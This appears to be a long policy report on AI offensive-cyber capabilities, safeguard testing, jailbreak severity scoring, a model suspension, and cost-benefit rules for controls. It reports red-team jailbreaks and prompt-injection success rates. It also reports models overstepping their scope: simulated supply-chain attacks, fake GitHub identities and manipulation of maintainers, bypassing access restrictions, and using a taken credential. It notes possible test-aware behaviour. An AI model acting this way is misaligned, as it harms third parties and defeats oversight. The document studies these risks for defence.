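With each stronger model, defenders must again race to prepare before open-weight models catch up. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. If open-weight models still lag by as much as they did in July, they could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

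Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, working through a list of known flaws is less likely to stop an attack that doesn't depend on a planted one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. Harrow could start on the last two without waiting for a maintainer.

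### Does staging favour large firms?

Anthropic's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. They could secure their products and learn to work with the new models months before smaller competitors. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could also gain an advantage over start-ups that sell similar services. They may keep some of the customers they win in the meantime, even if access later becomes equal.

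Anthropic replies that securing widely used software protects the most people, and that the restriction is temporary. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It has given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for similar work. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues for including maintainers, who face growing numbers of AI-written bug reports and could use the same kind of tool to deal with them.

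The first part of the reply is convincing for Mozilla, whose users share the benefit, but less convincing for a bank that uses the model mainly to secure its own systems. The October tiers support the claim that access would widen, but they opened six months after the first partners started. A developer could limit the advantage by setting an end date for each exclusive stage in advance and requiring partners to report flaws they find in software others use.

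### What a small trial can miss

Suppose one customer in 10,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A trial with 200 customers, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June, would have a 2% chance of including one. With 10,000 customers the chance is about 63%, and with a million we should expect about 100 attackers. Vetting makes attackers even rarer among the first customers, so a trial without attacks is weak evidence about how the public would use the model.

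A developer can learn much more about the model's own behaviour from a small trial, because each customer gives the model many tasks. If 200 customers each ran 1,000 tasks and the model exceeded its authorisation in 0.07% of them, the developer could expect about 140 violations to study.

Developers can pay skilled people to act like malicious customers, as Anthropic did with its bug bounty, instead of waiting for real ones to appear. AISI's progress on Fable 5 shows how much an expert may find in a short time. Testers can reveal weaknesses in the safeguards, but not how many real attackers will look for them or what those attackers will do afterwards.

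The developer can expand access gradually. Going from 200 customers to 10,000 before reaching a million gives it a reasonable chance of seeing the first serious misuse while it has few accounts to investigate. This works only if the developer can recognise the misuse and is willing to delay the next step. Some attackers will behave well until the model is public, so the developer has to keep monitoring after that.

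## How are safeguards tested, and what should follow when one fails?

Testers who pose as malicious customers can attack one safeguard at a time or the whole product. Developers publish results from both kinds of test, so it matters which kind a figure comes from. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, for example, describes the model alone.

### One safeguard or the whole system

Suppose Harrow's thief disguises her requests for an exploit, and that the model alone fails to refuse 10% of them while an output classifier alone misses 5%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of her requests get past both. But a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier. If every request the classifier misses also gets past the model, 5% get through, ten times as many. Testing each safeguard separately can't show which figure is closer to the truth. In biology, OpenAI tries to make shared failures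 less likely by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

Testing the whole system gives the figure that matters to Harrow, but it can hide a weakness. A strong classifier may stop so much that nobody notices the model's own refusals getting worse. Developers therefore also need the separate tests to find out what to repair.

The same model can have different safeguards in different products. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions can pause Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, but it doesn't cover Astra in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces that other companies' software uses. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests into a sequence or pause the conversation. A company may therefore learn little about an agent it has built by looking at a good test result in ChatGPT.

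### Old attacks, new attacks and outside testers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. OpenAI has asked outside experts to try to bypass all its defences together, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would.

For Astra, OpenAI also ran automated attackers, many of which could read the model's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Customers can see neither, so a defence that holds up against these attackers should do better against ordinary ones. One part of this work took about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, counting only what Astra itself used. The attackers found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

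A regression test repeats old attacks to check that a change hasn't reopened a weakness. OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, along with systematic variations of known attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. Such tests are easy to repeat with every new version, but they provide little evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Testers also have to account for attackers who try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, studied prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page try to redirect a model. Using 1,810 attacks, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, compared with 27% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. The two tests used different attacks, but part of the gap arises because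 OpenAI's figure is for single attempts and Gray Swan's is for 15. At OpenAI's rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time.

Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks of Astra before its release. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which helped them find weak points. They first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked forbidden help, then whether the model could still do the work, since a jailbreak may also make the model less capable. OpenAI reports that the companies found no jailbreak that met its criteria. That is reassuring about serious jailbreaks, but one that unlocked only a little help might not have met those criteria.

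These companies had worked with OpenAI before. That experience makes them better at finding weaknesses, but a company that hopes for another contract is less independent than a public body such as AISI. A fully independent assessor would also choose what to test and publish its own results.

### From an attacker's hours to an estimate of risk

A developer needs more than a thorough list of jailbreaks to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one way to decide in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. With Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, AISI wrote an example safety case for a hypothetical developer. The case must support the claim that the safeguards keep the risk from misuse of an AI assistant below a level set in advance.

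The developer first has red-teamers act as malicious users and record how much work it takes to get past the safeguards and obtain harmful help. If they can't test everything at once, they test the parts separately and combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. This estimate can miss failures that the safeguards share, so the developer should check it with at least some tests of the whole system.

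The developer then puts the estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how many attackers the extra effort would deter. The calculation also depends on how dangerous the AI model would be without safeguards and how many people would try to misuse it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 people a year would try to use a model to rob firms like Harrow. Without the model, 4% would succeed, and with its full help, 20% would. Anyone who gives up on the model tries the robbery without it, so each attacker who gets past the safeguards adds 0.16 successful attacks on average.

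| Situation | Effort to get past the safeguards | Attackers who persist | Extra successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | None | 200 | 32 |
| At release | 40 hours | 20 | 3.2 |
| After someone finds a faster jailbreak | 5 hours | 120 | 19.2 |

If the developer has set a limit of five extra attacks a year, it can release the model with these safeguards. The limit allows up to 31 persistent attackers. The developer can estimate in advance the number of hours of effort below which more than 31 would get through, perhaps 25, and respond as soon as any tester gets through in less time.

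AISI's safety case includes this kind of trigger because new jailbreaks will appear after release and more people will look for them. The developer keeps measuring the risk, for instance through repeated tests or a bounty for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes who can use the model. In the example, the faster jailbreak would lead to about 0.7 extra attacks if the developer fixed it in two weeks, but 9.6 if the fix took six months.

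The number of attackers who would persist is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can observe it directly. The model above also assumes that each attacker has to do the work herself. If one person spends 40 hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes. A week's work won't deter a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about a release can use it to find which number they disagree about.

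### When a model leaves its authorised scope

AISI's example covers only malicious users. Developers also need to know how often a model exceeds its assigned task without being asked to, and published results on this vary greatly.

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots placed near very hard cyber tasks | OpenAI | GPT‑5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of runs, Astra in none |
| Services outside an approved security test | OpenAI | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber exploited them in 5.51% of runs, GPT‑6 Cyber in 0.07% |
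| Simulated attacks on outside software projects, with internet use not mentioned in the scope | AISI | Astra took part in 60 of 499 runs (12%) |
| The same, with internet use more explicitly ruled out | AISI | Astra took part in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| A later report on simulated attacks of this kind | AISI | Astra in 29.2% of runs, GPT‑5.6 Sol in 6.3% |

A honeypot is a decoy that no honest user has a reason to attack. In OpenAI's test, described earlier, the decoys held a second copy of the answer and were easier to break into than the real target. Astra left the decoys alone and solved the real task in 1.3% of runs. ETV Bharat's figures for the two Cyber models come from later tests, run without the safety instructions that OpenAI normally gives the models.

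The AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a security exercise from real supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. In July 2026, it ran the exercise 122 times with several models. AISI reported that in 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT‑5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain projects there.

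According to OpenAI, the instructions had named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Willison therefore found the attacks unsurprising. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but OpenAI didn't hear about it until August 3, nine days after the exercise began.

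On September 28, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI simulated everything in these tests, so no real project was at risk. The 29.2% figure, for a pre-release version with classifiers off, comes from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The 12% and 0.4% figures come from OpenAI's system card for Astra.

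### Why OpenAI and AISI got opposite results

OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its scope much better than Sol, but AISI found that Astra did worse. The missing classifiers can't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI's honeypot test also ran without active cyber safeguards. Three other differences may explain it.

The measured violation rate depends partly on how clearly the instructions set the scope. In AISI's runs, ruling out internet use more explicitly cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Tests that leave the boundary vague will therefore find far more violations than tests that spell it out, even with the same model. Differences in the scenarios and in what counts as an attack may also explain why AISI's two reports give different rates for Astra.

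The kind of temptation differs too, because OpenAI's honeypots were two planted services close to the assigned task. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general, but the company says it built no training exercises to match this test. A model could learn to leave nearby systems alone without learning not to trick a volunteer programmer into accepting harmful code. Astra may also be better than Sol at completing such a long deception.

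Finally, models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In AISI's simulation, another AI model invented the results of Astra's actions, and Astra sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If Astra attacked only when it rightly believed that nobody could be hurt, AISI's figures overstate the danger. But AISI notes that other developers' models have described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope, so a model that attacks only when it believes nobody can be hurt could still attack real systems. Suspicion could also make a model behave unusually well. In the honeypot test, when Astra wrote about being tested, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also considered whether there was a decoy. Astra therefore probably did not score zero just because it had spotted the trap, unless it did so without writing it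 down.

Astra's result of zero is good evidence that OpenAI fixed something close to the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but weak evidence about other kinds of overreach. In an OpenAI test of everyday office work, Astra tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them with Astra and 73 with Sol. One flag was for taking a secret credential from a running service and using it to read messages without permission.

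A customer can reduce the risk by stating exactly which systems a model may touch. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't prevent every violation. At AISI's lower rate, a thousand comparable tasks would still produce about four violations. A requirement to ask permission helps only if a person who can refuse reads the request. Astra often asked AISI's simulated user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

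### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 12, the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

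Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

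The fix also caused more false alarms in routine coding, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce them.

The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and applies to one technique. It is a good regression test result, since the old attack now almost always fails. But it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a determined person who knew about the fix and looked for a way around it.

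### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked as a precaution, and none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

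The government showed its view mainly through its actions. It treated the report as a national-security matter, gave Anthropic no time to prepare, and included Mythos 5 even though the report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what the bypass implied. If researchers could get past the safeguards within days of launch, a hostile government might get further.

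Anthropic has the better argument about the uplift shown in the report. But its comparison with other models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, which may be less than the technique could have produced. A fuller test would apply the bypass to much harder tasks and check whether Fable 5 then outperformed weaker models. Red-teamers did something similar with Astra when they ran jailbroken versions of it through an exploit benchmark.

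Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists were satisfied even with the safeguards in place when the government issued its order, and the new classifier would have prevented little harm while interrupting more honest programmers. Anthropic may still have been right to add it, since the fix helped bring the model back.

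The suspension also harmed security, because defenders using Mythos 5 to search their software for flaws lost access to it for at least two weeks. A developer that finds a narrow bypass can usually keep the model available while it reproduces the problem, blocks the technique and its close variants, and adds them to its regression tests. Suspension makes more sense for a universal jailbreak that gives strong help with real attacks, particularly if people are already sharing it and the fix will take more than a few hours.

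### A common scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, using a scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
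| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low for capability gain and breadth. The company published no scores for the other two criteria.

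The June draft doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, and the choice of method could change the result. Suppose each criterion gets between 0 and 3 points. A famous, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new would score 9 out of 12 if we add the points, but 0 if we multiply them. Multiplying, or requiring a minimum capability gain before the other criteria count, fits the idea of uplift better than adding does.

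A score can also change quickly. Discoverability jumps when someone posts the technique online, while capability gain falls as free models improve, so whoever maintains the scale would have to periodically rescore important jailbreaks.

In a draft, Anthropic proposes to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the worst class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. The draft gives much less detail about jailbreaks that are dangerous but haven't yet caused a disaster, where a deadline would help most. Anthropic also set up a programme for researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks, and planned a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

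Fortune (2026) reported that the plan included a shared playbook for responding, as well as the scores. On September 1, OpenAI said it was still working with industry partners to define a common rating system. Even a finished system would be voluntary unless a government adopted it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could also still give the same bypass different scores for capability gain, but they would at least know what to test next.

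### What governments can order, and on what evidence

No general US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The government has to use powers written for other purposes or ask companies to cooperate, as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 to vetted partners.

Export control is the strongest power the US government has used so far. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to restrict exports of goods, software and technology for national security or foreign policy reasons. Under the Act's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so an export order can affect a company's own staff.

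The Act doesn't require the government to prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold, that a jailbreak gives attackers uplift, or that anyone has misused it. It also exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies, though a company can still argue that an order exceeds the Act or violates the Constitution. This lets officials act within hours in a real emergency, but also on a report that nobody has checked properly.

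The power targets foreign access, so it is poorly suited to concerns about what any user might do with a model. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American thief could have kept using Fable 5. After the suspension, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. Such testing could give officials better evidence before the next dispute, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

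The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers written specifically for AI models. The Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, including after a warning from an independent scientific panel. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm across the EU, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, after the Fable 5 episode.

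The European process requires more evidence and gives the developer more chance to respond. If the Commission had received Amazon's report, an evaluation could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before anyone lost access. But it might be too slow if criminals were already using a universal jailbreak against hospitals. A better law might allow an immediate order that expires after a week or two unless the government publishes test results that justify keeping it, or shows them to a court.

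Even an order to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market would leave Harrow's thief with the copy she had already downloaded.

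## How can controls be weighed against each other as evidence changes?

The US export order against Fable 5 was fast and needed little evidence, while the EU's process is slower and needs more. Which is better depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how much damage the control itself would do. A short calculation makes those judgements explicit.

### A rule for one control

Four quantities matter over a fixed period, such as the next three months:

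- p is the probability that the attack path causes harm in that period.
- H is the size of that harm, counting only what attackers could not have done with other tools.
- r is the share of the harm that the control would prevent.
- C is the cost of the control, including the defensive work it stops people from doing.

On average, the control prevents p × r × H of harm. Considered alone, it is worthwhile when that amount exceeds C, which happens when p is above C ÷ (r × H).

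Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model might let criminals rob thousands of firms like Harrow within three months, causing $500 million more harm than existing tools allow.

| Control | r | C | Worthwhile alone when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.2 | $0.5 million | 0.5% |
| Restricted access | 0.6 | $6 million | 2% |
| Pause | 0.95 | $60 million | About 12.6% |

The pause prevents the most harm but needs the strongest evidence to justify it, because it costs ten times as much as restricted access and prevents only about 1.6 times as much harm.

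If Ines and other consultants lose the model for three months, some flaws they would have found stay open. The resulting thefts are easy to overlook, but they count toward C because they are harm caused by the control. Defenders suffered a similar loss when the Fable 5 suspension also took Mythos 5 away from them.

H falls as other tools improve. If an open-weight model could do three quarters of the same damage, H would drop to $125 million and the three thresholds would rise to 2%, 8% and about 51%. Restricted access could then be a poor choice even if everyone agreed that the attack path was real.

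The rule counts everyone's losses, but a developer bears the losses from a pause while Harrow bears those from the theft. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that the people who control such risks are often not the people exposed to them. A developer that counted only its own losses would adopt too few controls.

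### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the developer initially estimates a 1% chance that the path is usable, and assumes for now that criminals would certainly use it. With p at 1%, only monitoring is worthwhile.

The developer then arranges an expert-led test. The model has a 55% chance of passing if the path is usable and still has a 5% chance if it isn't, perhaps because the test network has no defenders. The model passes. Because a pass is 11 times as likely if the path is usable, the odds that it is usable rise from 1:99 to 1:9, and p becomes 10%.

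Restricted access would now prevent $30 million of expected harm at a cost of $6 million. A pause would prevent $47.5 million of expected harm but cost $60 million, so it would still cost more than it saves.

If the model passed another test of the same strength, p would rise to 55%. If it failed, p would fall to 5%. But these figures assume the tests are independent. If both use the same undefended network, another pass would add little evidence. Testing whether the path still works on a defended network would be more useful.

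Capability tests also can't show whether anyone will attack. If there is only a one in ten chance that criminals would use a working path within three months, the first pass raises p from 0.1% to 1%, which is enough to justify monitoring but not restricted access.

### What each control adds

A control can pass the rule and still be the wrong choice. The table shows the options when p is 15%, which is high enough that a pause is worthwhile by itself.

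| Option | Harm prevented | Expected saving | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% | $15.0 million | $0.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Restricted access | 60% | $45.0 million | $6.0 million | $39.0 million |
| Monitoring and restricted access | 68% | $51.0 million | $6.5 million | $44.5 million |
| Pause | 95% | $71.3 million | $60.0 million | $11.3 million |
| All three | 98.4% | $73.8 million | $66.5 million | $7.3 million |

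The pause gains $11.3 million compared with doing nothing, but monitoring and restricted access together gain about four times as much. Once those two are in place, the pause has less harm left to prevent, and adding it is worthwhile only when p is above about 39%.

The combined figures are based on the assumption that the controls fail independently, so that monitoring catches 20% of the attacks that restricted access misses. But if monitoring catches only people the access checks would have turned away, it adds nothing. If it is particularly good at spotting approved users who misbehave, the two controls together could prevent up to 80% of the harm. Monitoring is cheap enough here to be worth adding even if it prevents only one more attack in 150.

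One event can defeat several controls at once. Someone who steals the model's parameters bypasses every check on the developer's servers, but not software updates or the target's own defences. A developer that wants protection against this kind of failure therefore gains more from helping maintainers fix flaws than from adding another filter to its own servers.

### Acting while the tests continue

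A developer can apply a control for a week and then decide again, rather than choosing for the whole three months. This can be right when the evidence is too weak to support a longer control, especially if waiting would allow irreversible harm.

If p is still 1% and the expert-led test takes a week, restricting access for that week costs about $0.46 million, a thirteenth of the three-month cost. The restriction prevents about $0.23 million of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile on those figures.

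But if the model stays open during the test, criminals may collect exploits and keep them. Suppose restricting access afterwards would then prevent only 40% of the harm instead of 60%. The model has a 5.5% chance of passing the test, counting misleading passes. If it passes, p would rise to 10%, and the early restriction would save a further $9.2 million on average over the remaining twelve weeks. Multiplying that by 5.5% adds about $0.51 million to the expected benefit of restricting access now, bringing the total to $0.74 million. This makes a one-week restriction worthwhile, but a three-month restriction on the same evidence still would not be.

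The calculation depends on the developer being able to reverse a control but not an exploit. Some controls are harder to reverse than they look. A developer can restart a paused training run, but if a hospital loses model access during a break-in, restoring access later doesn't make up for the hours it went without the model.

Temporary controls can easily become permanent, because whoever lifts one may get the blame for a later attack. The developer should set a review date at the start and write down which results would end the control. It might lift the restriction if the model fails a harder test, or if most users have installed fixes for the flaws the attack path depends on. It should also reconsider if an open-weight model gains the same ability, because the restriction would then do little to prevent attacks, even though the overall danger would have grown.

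Someone also has to decide what happens to a control if its review date passes without a review. A burdensome control based on weak evidence should lapse, so that those who want to keep it have to make their case. A control that imposes little burden and protects against very severe harm should stay until the review is finished.

### How defenders rank software flaws

People who manage software flaws already use a graded system of this kind. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sorts flaws with a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that helps coordinate responses to flaws, publishes its definitions. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* separates three states of evidence:

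- None means that there is no evidence of attacks and no public proof of concept.
- Public proof of concept means that exploit code is publicly available, or that the way to exploit the flaw is well known.
- Active means that credible public reports show real attackers using the exploit.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) combines this evidence with three other questions: whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control, and how much it would affect essential services and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four responses. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner, and "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

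These are the responses for a flaw that an attacker can exploit automatically to gain total control:

| Evidence | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active exploitation | Attend | Act | Act |

If Harrow counts as low impact, it can fix such a flaw on its normal schedule until attacks begin. A water utility with the same flaw should fix it sooner, even if nobody has published an exploit, because the consequences of an attack could be severe. However, only reported attacks lead to "Act".

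In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. CyberScoop lists the order's criteria as public exposure, full automation, control over the system and evidence of real attacks. Agencies have three days to fix flaws that meet at least three of these criteria, whereas past deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

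CISA examined one agency's flaws and found that 1% would need fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. A graded rule can therefore be much stricter about a few cases without adding to the total work. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the section responsible for CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline.

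### What carries over to AI systems

SSVC's separation of evidence from consequences also works for AI. A developer can record that a path has succeeded only in a laboratory and still respond strongly because the possible harm is great. CISA also recommends dating each answer about exploitation, because the evidence changes. For an AI model, the record should also include the version and the tools, since a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one had never completed.

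SSVC has no category for "unknown". CISA chooses the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and CERT/CC records "none" if an adequate search finds no exploit. A value of "none" may just mean that the databases have no entry. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an automated version that looks for reported attacks, known exploits and phrases such as "proof of concept" in a flaw's description, and assigns "none" to everything else.

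That default is reasonable for software flaws, because the great majority have no record of use by attackers. A new AI model has no such history, so its developer should distinguish paths that testers tried and failed to complete from paths nobody has tested. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is one way to handle untested or poorly tested paths.

An earlier version of SSVC counted private evidence of exploitation as a proof of concept if someone vouched for it, but the current version requires the proof to be public. If AI developers followed the current version, their own successful tests would usually count as "none" until somebody published the exploits. An AI version of SSVC should count such tests and record whether an outsider has checked them.

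SSVC also doesn't cover the choice between remedies. CISA's guide advises organisations to track whether a fix is available and how hard it is to install, but these factors don't change the flaw's priority. That is less of a problem when the usual remedy is a patch. But an AI model's developer has to choose between controls that differ greatly in cost, so it also needs something like the rule above.

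Even sorting evidence into categories takes judgement. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that people may interpret SSVC's qualitative questions inconsistently. Adding a probability could help, but it also creates difficulties. In an example from CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points*, a flaw counts as actively exploited if its estimated chance of being exploited within 30 days is above 90%, even if nobody has reported an attack.

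The group that produces the scores avoids sorting them into labelled categories, because a cut-off at 50% would separate 49.9% from 50.1% while treating 50.1% and 99.9% alike. CERT/CC accepts this loss of information because people have to choose from a limited number of responses. The cut-offs should at least be based on the costs of those responses. In CERT/CC's example, the lowest category covers everything below 30%, so the thresholds for monitoring, restricted access and a pause would all fall within it.

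### Thresholds that include probabilities

Jackson and colleagues criticise AI developers for using yes-or-no capability thresholds, which treat a model as either risky or safe. They want thresholds based on the probability of harm, with estimates that change as evidence arrives. A few companies have used numerical thresholds, but not ones based on the probability of harm. The developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework used a twofold time saving on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped that threshold.

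The Berkeley researchers propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects another. Their phishing example includes nodes for how believable the attackers' deceptive messages are and how often defenders detect them. When evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the others.

In an invented three-node network, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can complete an attack path, a 50% chance that an attacker could get past its safeguards, and a 20% chance that someone will try. If these are independent, the probability p that all three are true is 2%. A test then proves that the model can complete the path, which raises p to 10%. If the developer improves the safeguards until only 10% of attackers would get past them, p falls back to 2%. OpenAI's decision to release Astra after rating it Critical followed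 the same logic.

A full network can also represent connections that simple multiplication leaves out. For instance, news of the successful test might persuade more criminals to try.

Jackson and colleagues don't propose a probability at which the risk becomes intolerable, because they consider that a question for society. They also object to comparing each new model only with earlier AI systems, since many small increases can add up to a large risk that nobody approved. This is a fair criticism of the rule above if people use it alone, because five models could each add $100 million of harm and still pass the test. When someone is choosing a control, H should still exclude the harm that other tools allow, because the control can't prevent it. But governments and developers also need to watch the total across models.

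### Green, yellow and red zones

Some researchers doubt that probabilities can yet be used as thresholds. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative standard because quantitative ones "cannot currently be evaluated reliably". They thought linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than the science could support.

Risk zones are a compromise, since they allow graded responses without a precise probability. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses three:

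| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger protections and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough |

A yellow line gives early warning, while a red line marks an outcome the laboratory considers unacceptable. None of the 18 models in its study crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but the study ended in July 2025, so it does not cover models such as Mythos Preview or Astra.

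The yellow zone is the most useful part because it lets a developer respond to partial evidence, such as a model that finds flaws quickly but can't yet move through a network. With only a red line for complete attacks, a developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed it because one step is uncertain. The weakness of zones is that they fix the response regardless of its downsides. In the invented example, a developer might put a path with a 15% chance of harm in the red zone and suspend the model, though restricted access and monitoring would do more good overall.

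### What if the inputs are guesses?

Many of the numbers will be guesses, but some decisions don't depend on the exact figures. Suppose experts put p anywhere from 5% to 20% and H anywhere from $250 million to $1 billion. Even with the lowest figures, restricted access prevents $7.5 million of expected harm and costs $6 million, so it is worth applying under any of these estimates. A pause costs $60 million and prevents between about $12 million and $190 million of expected harm, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which estimates are right. The developer should therefore apply the restriction now and gather better evidence before deciding on a pause.

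Expert estimates can also be updated with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving an expert's estimate the weight of an imaginary sample. If a guess of 10% counts as 20 observed cases, it represents two successful attacks. If 80 real cases then include two successes, the combined estimate is 4 out of 100, or 4%. In cybersecurity, however, the data may be biased or slow to arrive. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products.

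A more serious problem is that someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. Goemans and colleagues' concern about false rigour applies especially here, because an invented probability looks more objective than an openly stated judgement. Developers should record their estimates before they see the test results and let outsiders challenge them. The numbers are more useful for comparing controls than for certifying that a model is safe.

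### When rare disasters dominate

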